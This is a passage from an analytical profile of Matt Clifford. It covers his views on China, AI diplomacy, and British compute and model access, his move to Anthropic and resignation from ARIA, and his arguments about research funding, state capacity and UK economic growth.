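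Two years later, in *TiB 193*, Clifford summarised the economist Noah Smith's case that China's catch-up growth was ending. Countries grow fast while they copy richer ones, then slow down as each new investment adds less. China also had a property crisis, power shortages and a crackdown on its own technology companies. Clifford reported this as a minority view to watch, but did not adopt it.

Clifford was surer about Taiwan. He called Chinese military action there "by far the world's gravest geopolitical threat" and thought a weaker Chinese economy would not remove it. His "bear case on the US", which he took from the essayist Tanner Greer and the former defence official Keith Payne, was about the country's ability to deter China. The US has long left unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan. Payne argued that such ambiguity works only if the opponent believes the US might act irrationally,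 and if American military superiority makes the uncertainty worse for the opponent than for the US. Payne and Greer thought the US no longer had that superiority around Taiwan.

Clifford's advice to use the American version is riskier than it sounds, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war there would damage American AI too, and a country that had picked the American side would have no alternative to fall back on.

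### A thin agreement with China

Clifford spent part of 2023 arranging for China to attend the Bletchley summit. He told ChinaTalk that an international conversation about governing AI would not have been credible without at least inviting China, and admitted the invitation was unpopular with some in the prime minister's party. In Beijing he found he was "pushing on an open door".

Clifford described the Bletchley summit as having two layers. The global layer was a declaration that AI carried serious risks, and the organisers had called it "thin" from the start. He thought the other layer, among Western countries, was already thick and getting thicker. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that Bletchley was an easy case, because agreeing that a technology matters is much easier than agreeing to limit it. Clifford said that was fair, but argued that the moment might not return. In late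 2023 China felt far behind in AI, and export controls seemed to be working. Chinese confidence then recovered so quickly that he wasn't sure he could have got even the thin agreement six months later.

China has kept talking to the US about AI, which counts mildly against this theory. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November and that Trump said, without giving details, that they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in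 military decisions made with AI, but neither side put that in a written statement.

An incident channel between the US and China is more practical than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, if both sides use it. Apart from that, the new US-China arrangements also contain little, and less of it is in writing. Britain chose the guests and helped write the text in 2023, but no medium-sized democracy took part in the 2026 talks between the US and China.

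ChinaTalk also asked about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Clifford thought supporters and opponents often talked past each other because they had different threats in mind. Letting more people inspect the code may make software more secure, but it doesn't address fears about what a criminal could do with a powerful model. He suspected that the most persuasive argument against openness in Washington was that China would be much further behind without Western open models. He was also sceptical about companies' motives, saying that "open is a great strategy when you're behind" and that Meta's Llama 2 would have been unremarkable if it weren't open. By the same reasoning, openness should suit Britain and Germany, as he had proposed in TiB 154, although China would be free to use whatever they released.

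### Nineteen days without Fable

In the same interview Clifford doubted that Britain needed much compute of its own, because British companies could "rightly expect" to go on using AI hosted in allied countries for the foreseeable future. "It'd be weird if that stopped", he said, and if it did, Britain would probably have bigger problems. He still wanted a fairly small national reserve of compute, because chips were scarce and the government should be able to give some capacity to startups, academics and strategic projects whatever the market price.

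On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said that the US government had told it to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) called the implications for the UK "severe", because British companies that build on American models could fall a step behind. The reason for the order was unclear at first. Schneider said on ChinaTalk that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the administration about ways round the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

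Britain lost two models for 19 days, but the direct loss was probably small. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only on 9 June, which gave British companies three days to start depending on it. The order covered only those two models, so companies could go back to what they had been using the week before. They don't seem to have fallen behind American competitors either, since Schneider, an American user, read on Claude's website that Fable 5 was unavailable.

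This undermines Clifford's reason for being relaxed, though it doesn't refute his forecast, which was about access to AI in allied countries generally. He had imagined a cut-off as a symptom of a much larger rupture between allies, but this one happened quickly, over the security of one company's product, while the alliance carried on. Chatham House noted that the US had also temporarily limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so it wasn't quite a one-off. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treated such interventions as de facto licensing. Clifford's question in TiB 206 about being cut off by Amazon and Google was a better guide to June 2026 than the answer he gave two years later.

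More compute would not have solved the problem, because a British data centre can't run Fable 5 unless Anthropic supplies the model, and the order forbade that for foreign users. Chatham House recommended enough capacity in Britain for "critical inference", meaning the running of AI that important services depend on. This goes further than Clifford's reserve and would help if foreign data centres cut Britain off. If the model itself were banned, British users would also need another one to run, either an open model or one that Britain and its partners had built. Chatham House wanted a shared "technology stack" with other middle powers partly for such reasons. It still agreed with Clifford that shortages of energy, grid connections and laboratories would hold Britain back more than lack of access to models.

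### The move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had hired Clifford. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) described his job as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. A month earlier, while in dispute with Washington, the company had appointed its first chief global affairs officer. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was then facing a Pentagon blacklist and fights over export controls.

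Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, and the government had agreed. In a letter to the Commons science committee, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), said that officials learned of the job on 31 July and approved safeguards in August. Under these, Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help it.

MPs objected almost at once. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, wrote to the government on 4 September. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new role to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. Onwurah told Times Higher Education that "questions remain" about the conflict of interest. According to Stan, *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford replied on X that nobody had asked him to resign. These accounts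 can both be true, because the public row may have made his position untenable without anyone asking him to leave.

Tom Darling (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He argued that British AI companies would now have to compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who had got to know every important politician and official while he was supposed to be championing those companies. As ARIA's chair, Clifford could also see confidential information about firms that Anthropic might want to buy. Darling thought the move typical of a British technology sector that sees the country as "little more than an outpost in the US empire". Clifford said he joined because Anthropic "took seriously" his belief that people everywhere want "real agency" over how AI is used, a reason Darling found hollow.

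The charge about access is strong and doesn't depend on Clifford's motives. He could be honest and still know things about ministers and companies that are valuable to his employer. The charge about sovereignty is more complicated. Many British startups build products on American models and may be glad to have a well-connected compatriot at one of the suppliers, while those trying to sell a British alternative have good reason to be annoyed. Clifford had recommended the American version of AI in 2021, so he didn't betray a belief that Britain should avoid it. But he had also warned then that countries that take technology rather than make it give up political autonomy. "Agency over how it is used" is a much more modest goal than being a maker, and Anthropic can offer it without Britain owning anything.

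Darling wrote that Clifford would stay at ARIA for another six months as interim chair. McDonald set an earlier end date of 6 November and tightened the safeguards. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could help Anthropic, even indirectly through the wider AI sector. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with the company during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald expressed confidence in these rules but also ordered a review of how the department handles conflicts of interest. He didn't suggest that Clifford had misused any information.

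ARIA was already under pressure over its ties to American companies. Darling cited an investigation by the news site Democracy for Sale, which found that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to US technology firms and venture capital groups. The day after Clifford's announcement, ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, defended its American partnerships in Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Members of the House of Lords had pressed the agency about them, and she replied that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility". The government does not appear to have named a new chair by early December.

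## State capacity, science funding and British growth

Clifford came to ARIA through his business, EF. He told ChinaTalk that the big lesson of his career there was that if something valuable seems to be in short supply, you may have to invent a new way of funding it. EF applied this to companies and ARIA to science. In both cases, Clifford suspected that people capable of the work already existed, but that other careers rewarded them for doing something safer.

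### What ambitious people do instead

In *Technology entrepreneurship and the disruption of ambition*, Clifford (2017) gave a short history of "technologies of ambition", skills that let one person direct many others. Cardinal Wolsey rose through literacy, which in practice meant joining the Church. Napoleon used military command, J.P. Morgan used finance and Mark Zuckerberg used software. Clifford considered software the most powerful so far because it reaches billions of people, works in almost any industry and takes little money to get started.

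Each skill at first belonged to a tiny group. Clifford argued that it spread once institutions such as universities, military academies and business schools taught it, brought ambitious people together and helped them into their first positions. He wanted EF to do the same for startups. Accelerators, the usual training schemes for new companies, mostly required applicants to have a team and an idea, which shut out able people who had neither.

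The history is rather too simple. Napoleon did attend a military academy, but he also rose quickly because many noble officers had fled the Revolution. EF depends on the narrower claim that some good founders would never start a company unprompted. In *TiB 165*, Clifford recalled that critics in EF's early days often said nearly everyone who should be a founder already becomes one. His best answer was the evidence he cited in *TiB 221* that very talented people who start companies only under compulsion do better than the average founder around them. That is good evidence that the supply of founders isn't fixed, but it doesn't establish that society gains, since people that talented might also have been unusually useful in other work.

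Clifford's argument is also about money. In his April 2026 BBC interview, transcribed by Metacast, he said he had raised close to $1bn for venture funds over 15 years, none of it from British pension funds. He said his biggest investors were American state pension funds. British pension schemes, he said, held roughly three quarters of their assets in shares in the late 1990s and now hold about a quarter.

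Perennial Gale's *Some Might Say* summarises a warning from Josh Lerner, an economist who studies venture capital, to anyone who wants to fix this by directing more money at startups. Lerner argues that governments like handing out money but neglect the tax, regulation and labour rules that make a country worth investing in. Japan funded a venture industry directly for years, and the industry disappeared when the money stopped. Clifford's success in raising American money suggests that good British funds can find capital without pension reform, although the profits then go to American pensioners.

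### ARIA and meta-risk

Academics advance by publishing papers that other academics cite. A scientist who spends six years on something extraordinary and gets no result has little to show an appointments committee, so the sensible choice is work that will probably succeed but matter only a little. Clifford told ChinaTalk that ARIA creates different incentives in one part of the system by paying for work that may never produce a publication.

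He had been writing about such an agency since early 2020, when Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, was pressing for a British version of ARPA. ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, funded the work that led to the internet. It hires expert programme managers and lets them choose and steer risky projects with few layers of approval. In *TiB 100*, Clifford argued that people who admire ARPA for backing risky projects overlook the risk its founders took in designing the agency itself, which he called "meta-risk". A funder takes meta-risk when its whole way of working, and not just a single project, might turn out to be a mistake.

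When the government announced ARIA a year later, Clifford doubted in *TiB 153* that its thinking was radical enough. He argued that if Britain only needed more high-risk research, ministers could have adjusted the existing funders. He wanted the agency to have a thesis about what it was for and to let as few people as possible veto a project.

A strange proposal is less likely to be approved when more people can veto it. If five reviewers must all approve it and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so, its chance of approval is about 3%. With one programme director deciding alone, it would be 50%. But the five reviewers would also stop far more of the bad proposals.

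When readers asked what a truly different funder might look like, Clifford pointed them in *TiB 158* to seven sketches by the writer José Luis Ricon. He particularly liked an institute that would fund only young researchers. If one of them were another John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found computer science, an extra decade of his best work would make up for a lot of failures. Clifford admitted that the idea resembled EF's own model.

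In *TiB 203* (February 2022), Clifford noted that ARIA would be about the size of one of DARPA's six technical offices, and thought it should probably specialise. DARPA's great advantage is that the US defence department buys what it invents. ARIA had no such buyer, so without some other "bridge" to practical use, a British breakthrough could go unused. ARIA also lacked the defence mission that protects DARPA from politicians who want quick results, so it would need support from more than one party.

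ARIA got some of this. Parliament gave it unusual freedom through an act that Clifford described to the BBC as probably one of the shortest on the books. He said the act had cross-party backing. But the agency didn't specialise, and he now calls its remit "broad based". It also hadn't found a single organisation to fill the Pentagon's role. He told ChinaTalk that Britain's defence sector was too small to bring inventions into use, so programme directors had to plan how their work would reach users.

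His example of meta-risk in practice was "seed opportunities", small grants for ideas outside a programme's main direction. These are sensible but fairly mild, and far from Ricon's sketches. It is also hard to see how anyone could tell that the bigger gamble had failed. Clifford expects most projects to fail and wants people to judge ARIA on its whole portfolio, which may take decades to show results, but a badly run agency could make the same argument.

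Fewer vetoes also mean fewer chances for outsiders to object. In a report for the campaign organisation ETC Group, Thomas (2026) attacked ARIA for funding research on solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A programme director who backs a useless computer chip loses taxpayers some money, but an outdoor climate experiment might affect people who never agreed to it, and a veto has some value for them.

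### The charge of "easy mode"

Schneider, interviewing Clifford for ChinaTalk, objected more generally that new organisations with money and political protection are the pleasant part of government. He said talented technologists who join the US defence department often leave within two years because the existing system won't let them change anything. Clifford answered, "I'm playing on easy mode!" He said he knew people in Britain, more capable than himself, who had come away profoundly disillusioned.

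ARIA spends about 1% of Britain's public research budget. Clifford said the other 99% produces many excellent results, so he had never claimed that ARIA would repair the whole system. He also accepted that its freedoms would be harder to reproduce for something like pension reform, but he thought it would be "learned helplessness" to conclude that nothing works unless you start from scratch. In the BBC interview he called ARIA and the AI Security Institute "existence proofs" that public bodies can move as fast as the best startups. They do prove that, but they don't show whether an old department with millions of users could do the same, and Clifford himself said that neither body had "fixed the NHS".

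### Knowing enough to regulate AI

State capacity is a government's ability to understand a problem, hire people who can solve it and carry a decision through. Clifford thinks it matters especially for AI. He told ChinaTalk that most governments have too little of it, even if they only want to regulate.

Clifford had taken this up in his 2021 podcast episode with Jack Clark and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher. In the paper they discussed, Clark and Whittlestone argued that governments should monitor both AI research and the use of AI. Clifford's explanation in *TiB 180* was that private companies dominated the technology, so governments that wanted to shape it would need new abilities. A ministry can ban biased software from deciding benefit claims, for example, but it can't enforce the ban without someone to test the software for it, because it would have to take the supplier's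 word.

The AI Security Institute, which Clifford helped to design in 2023, does much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted. He attributed its early success in hiring to a clear mission and to first recruits good enough to attract others. He would look for a high tolerance for pain in people doing government work, as he would in founders for heavily regulated industries.

Clifford supported the case for monitoring with the saying that "what gets measured gets managed". This is only partly true, because a government can find a dangerous flaw and lack the legal power or the will to make the developer fix it. Measurement also draws attention towards whatever is easy to measure, which was the mechanism behind Christiano's "whimper". Still, a government that can't test AI systems is worse off in both respects.

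### Clarity, urgency and cover

Cummings has long argued that British ministers have little real power because permanent officials and process obstruct them. Clifford told ChinaTalk in 2024 that this was surely true much of the time. But when he worked on the AI institute and the Bletchley summit, he found that things get done if the people at the top are clear about what they want, treat it as urgent and protect the people doing the work. He thought nearly everything that goes wrong in government comes from a lack of clarity, vision or leadership.

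His AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is a good test of this. It contained 50 recommendations, and Starmer's government accepted them all. One of the main ones was to create AI growth zones, where companies could build data centres more quickly.

In April 2026 Clifford told the BBC that the zones had moved more slowly than he wanted. He blamed planning, infrastructure and electricity prices, which he said were the highest in Europe. He didn't fault Starmer, who "went hard on this", and he thought the government had done well on whatever it could do directly.

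The growth zones stalled even though they had clarity and the prime minister's protection. This supports Cummings's account, at least where a project needs the consent of planners, grid companies and neighbours. Clifford's account fits small new bodies, which can act without that consent. ARIA is one such body, and it is an awkward example for Cummings because he proposed it and Parliament approved it.

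Clifford now separates state capacity, about which he is "pretty optimistic", from the willingness to accept trade-offs. He said the environmental report for the Sizewell C nuclear power station ran to 44,000 pages because successive governments wouldn't upset the people who wanted such reports. The distinction is useful, but it makes his optimism rather easy, because state capacity includes the ability to carry out decisions against opposition.

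### "Make the UK Rich Again"

On 23 October 2025 Clifford gave a 14-minute speech at a conference held by the campaign group Looking for Growth in a music venue at London's O2. About 1,300 people attended the conference. *A speech that makes you proud to be British* (Pearce, 2025) describes Clifford as a co-founder of the group, but City AM's *Looking for Growth* names the founders as Lawrence Newport, his brother James and their friend Joe Reeve.

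Clifford began by saying that Britain was once the richest country in the world, and listed its discoveries and inventions, from gravity and penicillin to the railway, the stock exchange and football. The audience whooped, according to du Toit (2025). He then called the financial crisis and the 17 lost years that followed the biggest economic disaster in the country's history. South East Londoner's *MPs and entrepreneurs spoke at O2 arena event* quotes him as saying that Britain had broken its relationship with "history, risk and success".

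He also argued that people who care about other things should want growth first. In his view, a fairer society depends on growth because people look after each other when they feel they are "not scrapping over a shrinking pie". A safer society also needs growth, to create routes out of poverty and pay for well-lit streets.

Fixing Britain, an admirer's website, credits Clifford with saying that stagnation is a choice the country has been making for nearly 20 years. It also says he attributes Britain's past success to "permissionlessness". He developed this idea for the BBC, saying that English law and property rights had let even quite ordinary people try things for a thousand years, and that progress came from oddballs such as Isaac Newton, who was also absorbed in alchemy.

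His list of inventions partly contradicts him, because it includes the police, the postal service, modern sanitation and the NHS, all of which needed a state willing to tax and organise people. The historian Anton Howes gave a different explanation of British inventiveness on Clifford's own podcast, as Clifford reported in TiB 153. Howes found that, of more than 1,500 early inventors in his data, over 80% had met another inventor before they invented anything. He concluded that people pick up the habit of inventing from each other. This fits Clifford's case for EF and ARIA, which bring such people together, better than his case for removing rules.

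### Seventeen years, £16,000 and three times richer

The claim about 17 years without growth is roughly right for wages and wrong for output. Albanie (2026) writes in *Floreat Britannia in the era of AI* that real wages rose by 33% a decade from 1970 to 2007 and have hardly risen since. But Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jeremy Hunt* quotes Hunt, a former Conservative chancellor, as saying that GDP per head rose by about 15% after 2010. Hunt was defending his party's record, and starting in 2010 leaves out the fall during the recession, but the economy did still grow. Clifford made the more defensible claim in the BBC interview, that British workers hadn't had a pay rise for 18 or 19 years.

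Albanie also credits Clifford with calculating that each person would be £16,000 a year richer if Britain had stayed on its pre-2008 path. Clifford told the BBC the figure was £15,000. Both figures depend heavily on the growth rate assumed for the old path. For a country with an income of £40,000 a head, 10% more than 17 years ago, the loss is about £15,000 a head if it used to grow by 2.5% a year, but about £11,000 if it used to grow by 2%.

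A different comparison gives a much smaller loss. Reeves (2024), in her *Mais Lecture* as shadow chancellor, said that Britain would have been £140bn richer had it matched the average growth of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, over the past decade. She put this at £5,000 a household, which is about £2,000 a person. Her period is shorter, but most of the difference comes from what Britain is compared with. Hunt pointed out in *Chancellor Jeremy Hunt's speech at Bloomberg* that growth slowed in every G7 country after the crisis, so British choices can hardly explain the part of the slowdown they all shared.

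Clifford finds it "totally bizarre" to take comfort from other countries doing badly too, arguing that Britain didn't industrialise by checking whether anyone else had steam power. That is fine as a statement of ambition. But if he wants to say that stagnation was a choice, Reeves's comparison with similar countries is a better measure of what Britain might have gained by choosing differently.

The most striking figure is that Britain could be three times richer by 2065. Fixing Britain attributes a threefold gain to the difference between 1% and 3% annual growth, but the gain is threefold only when compared with today. Over 40 years, 3% growth multiplies income by about 3.3 and 1% growth multiplies it by about 1.5. Someone on £40,000 would reach £130,000 at 3% and £60,000 at 1%, so Britain would be only about 2.2 times richer than if it had grown at 1%.

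Growth of 3% a year has a precedent, since Albanie's figure for wages before 2007 works out at 2.9%, but Britain would have to sustain it for four decades. If the 3% refers to the whole economy and the population grows by 0.5% a year, income per head would rise about 2.7 times instead of 3.3.

Recent figures on British growth are mixed. The economy grew by just 0.1% in the last three months of 2025, according to City AM's *Top entrepreneurs demand ‘radical reset’ in new campaign*. Reeves (2026) said in her *Mansion House 2026 speech* that it grew faster than any other G7 economy at the start of 2026. John Healey, who became chancellor later that year, still called the country's growth "weak" in *Chancellor John Healey's growth speech 2026*.

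### Who loses from growth

City AM noted that nobody at the conference, held a month before the Budget, mentioned taxes, interest rates, public spending or the Bank of England. Its reporter suspected that discussing these subjects would reveal where the supposedly cross-party movement stood. Du Toit asked what kind of growth Looking for Growth wanted, and for whom. He also pointed out that some of its best-known campaigns, against graffiti and phone theft, needed civic pride and competent policing more than a bigger economy.

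The speech doesn't meet a standard that Clifford himself has set. He told the BBC that a government's priorities are whatever it holds constant while trading other things away. By that test, anyone proposing a programme for growth should say whose taxes will rise, which spending will be delayed and who will live next to the pylons. He did name some losers in the interview, such as planning lawyers and landlords who profit from a shortage of housing, but they are the easiest to name because few voters will mind if their profits fall.

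He argued that stagnation pushes people into fighting over a fixed amount, and that no one today would accept an equal share of the national income of 1900. This is a good case against redistribution without growth, but it doesn't follow that growth brings fairness. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, found that British inequality surged in the 1980s and has stayed high since, through good and bad economic years.

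Clifford's strongest argument is that opponents of change are visible and organised, while the people who would gain from it appear only in statistics. If a new house would overlook your garden, you can object, and a television crew can film you doing it. A 15-year-old who sleeps in a box room because too few houses were built doesn't know which house she would have lived in. Clifford calls the result of this imbalance a "vetocracy".

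He applied this to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. He called the disaster unforgivable and said a response was appropriate, but he thought the new rules had treated symptoms and added £100,000 to the cost of building every house in the country. That figure can't be right for every house, because the strictest rules apply to tall blocks of flats. In Metacast's machine-made transcript, he also gives the government's target as 1.5 million new homes a year, but that is the target for a whole parliament.

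The example can also support the case for regulation. Before the fire, the people whom better cladding rules would have saved were as invisible as the teenager in the box room. Clifford's distinction is a reason to count the people who don't get heard, including those who are alive because of a regulation.

### The worst adopter?

AI is Clifford's main answer to stagnation, and he cares more about using it than about inventing it. He told the BBC that Britain gained from the steam engine, but far more from building railways to every town. He thinks AI will transform the industries that the government expects to grow, such as finance, life sciences and the creative industries. British firms could boom if they adopt it quickly, but will lose business to foreign competitors if they don't.

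He had put this more bluntly in September 2025 at a Royal Television Society conference. Prescott and Saunders (2025) report in *Britain ‘complacent’ on AI take-up* that he warned of a "long, slow death" and claimed Britain was "probably the worst adopter of new technology in the developed world". He told the BBC only that Britain was slower than most of the OECD. Prescott and Saunders also cite a government review that found 8% of British manufacturers had introduced AI or machine learning. That is low, but without figures for other countries it doesn't show that Britain is the worst.

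The same review estimated that full and safe adoption could raise productivity by 1.5% a year for a decade. Added to growth of 1%, that would make 2.5%, still short of the 3% target even if everything went well. The obstacles it found were high upfront costs, a lack of skills, patchy information and uncertainty about regulation.

Amol Rajan, who interviewed Clifford for the BBC, worried about wealth without work, in which AI enriches its owners and wages stop mattering. Clifford expected many firms to fail or shrink but thought there would almost certainly still be entry-level office jobs. His example was chess, which has become far more popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. He admitted that chess is a niche. It is also entertainment, and people watch it because humans are playing, a reason that doesn't apply to office work such as conveyancing.

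He took one version of Rajan's worry very seriously. The welfare state can cushion people who lose from new technology because the winners pay tax in the same country. With AI, the winners might be in California, and Britain would lose revenue just when it had more people to support. So he wants some successful British AI companies as well as rapid adoption.

Even with both, the gains might not spread far. Finance and professional services are concentrated in London, and the Resolution Foundation found that gaps in income and productivity between parts of Britain were already large and persistent. Clifford wants better transport and more productive smaller cities, but he said that moving to London was probably still one of the best options for a young person in his native Bradford who only wanted a higher income.
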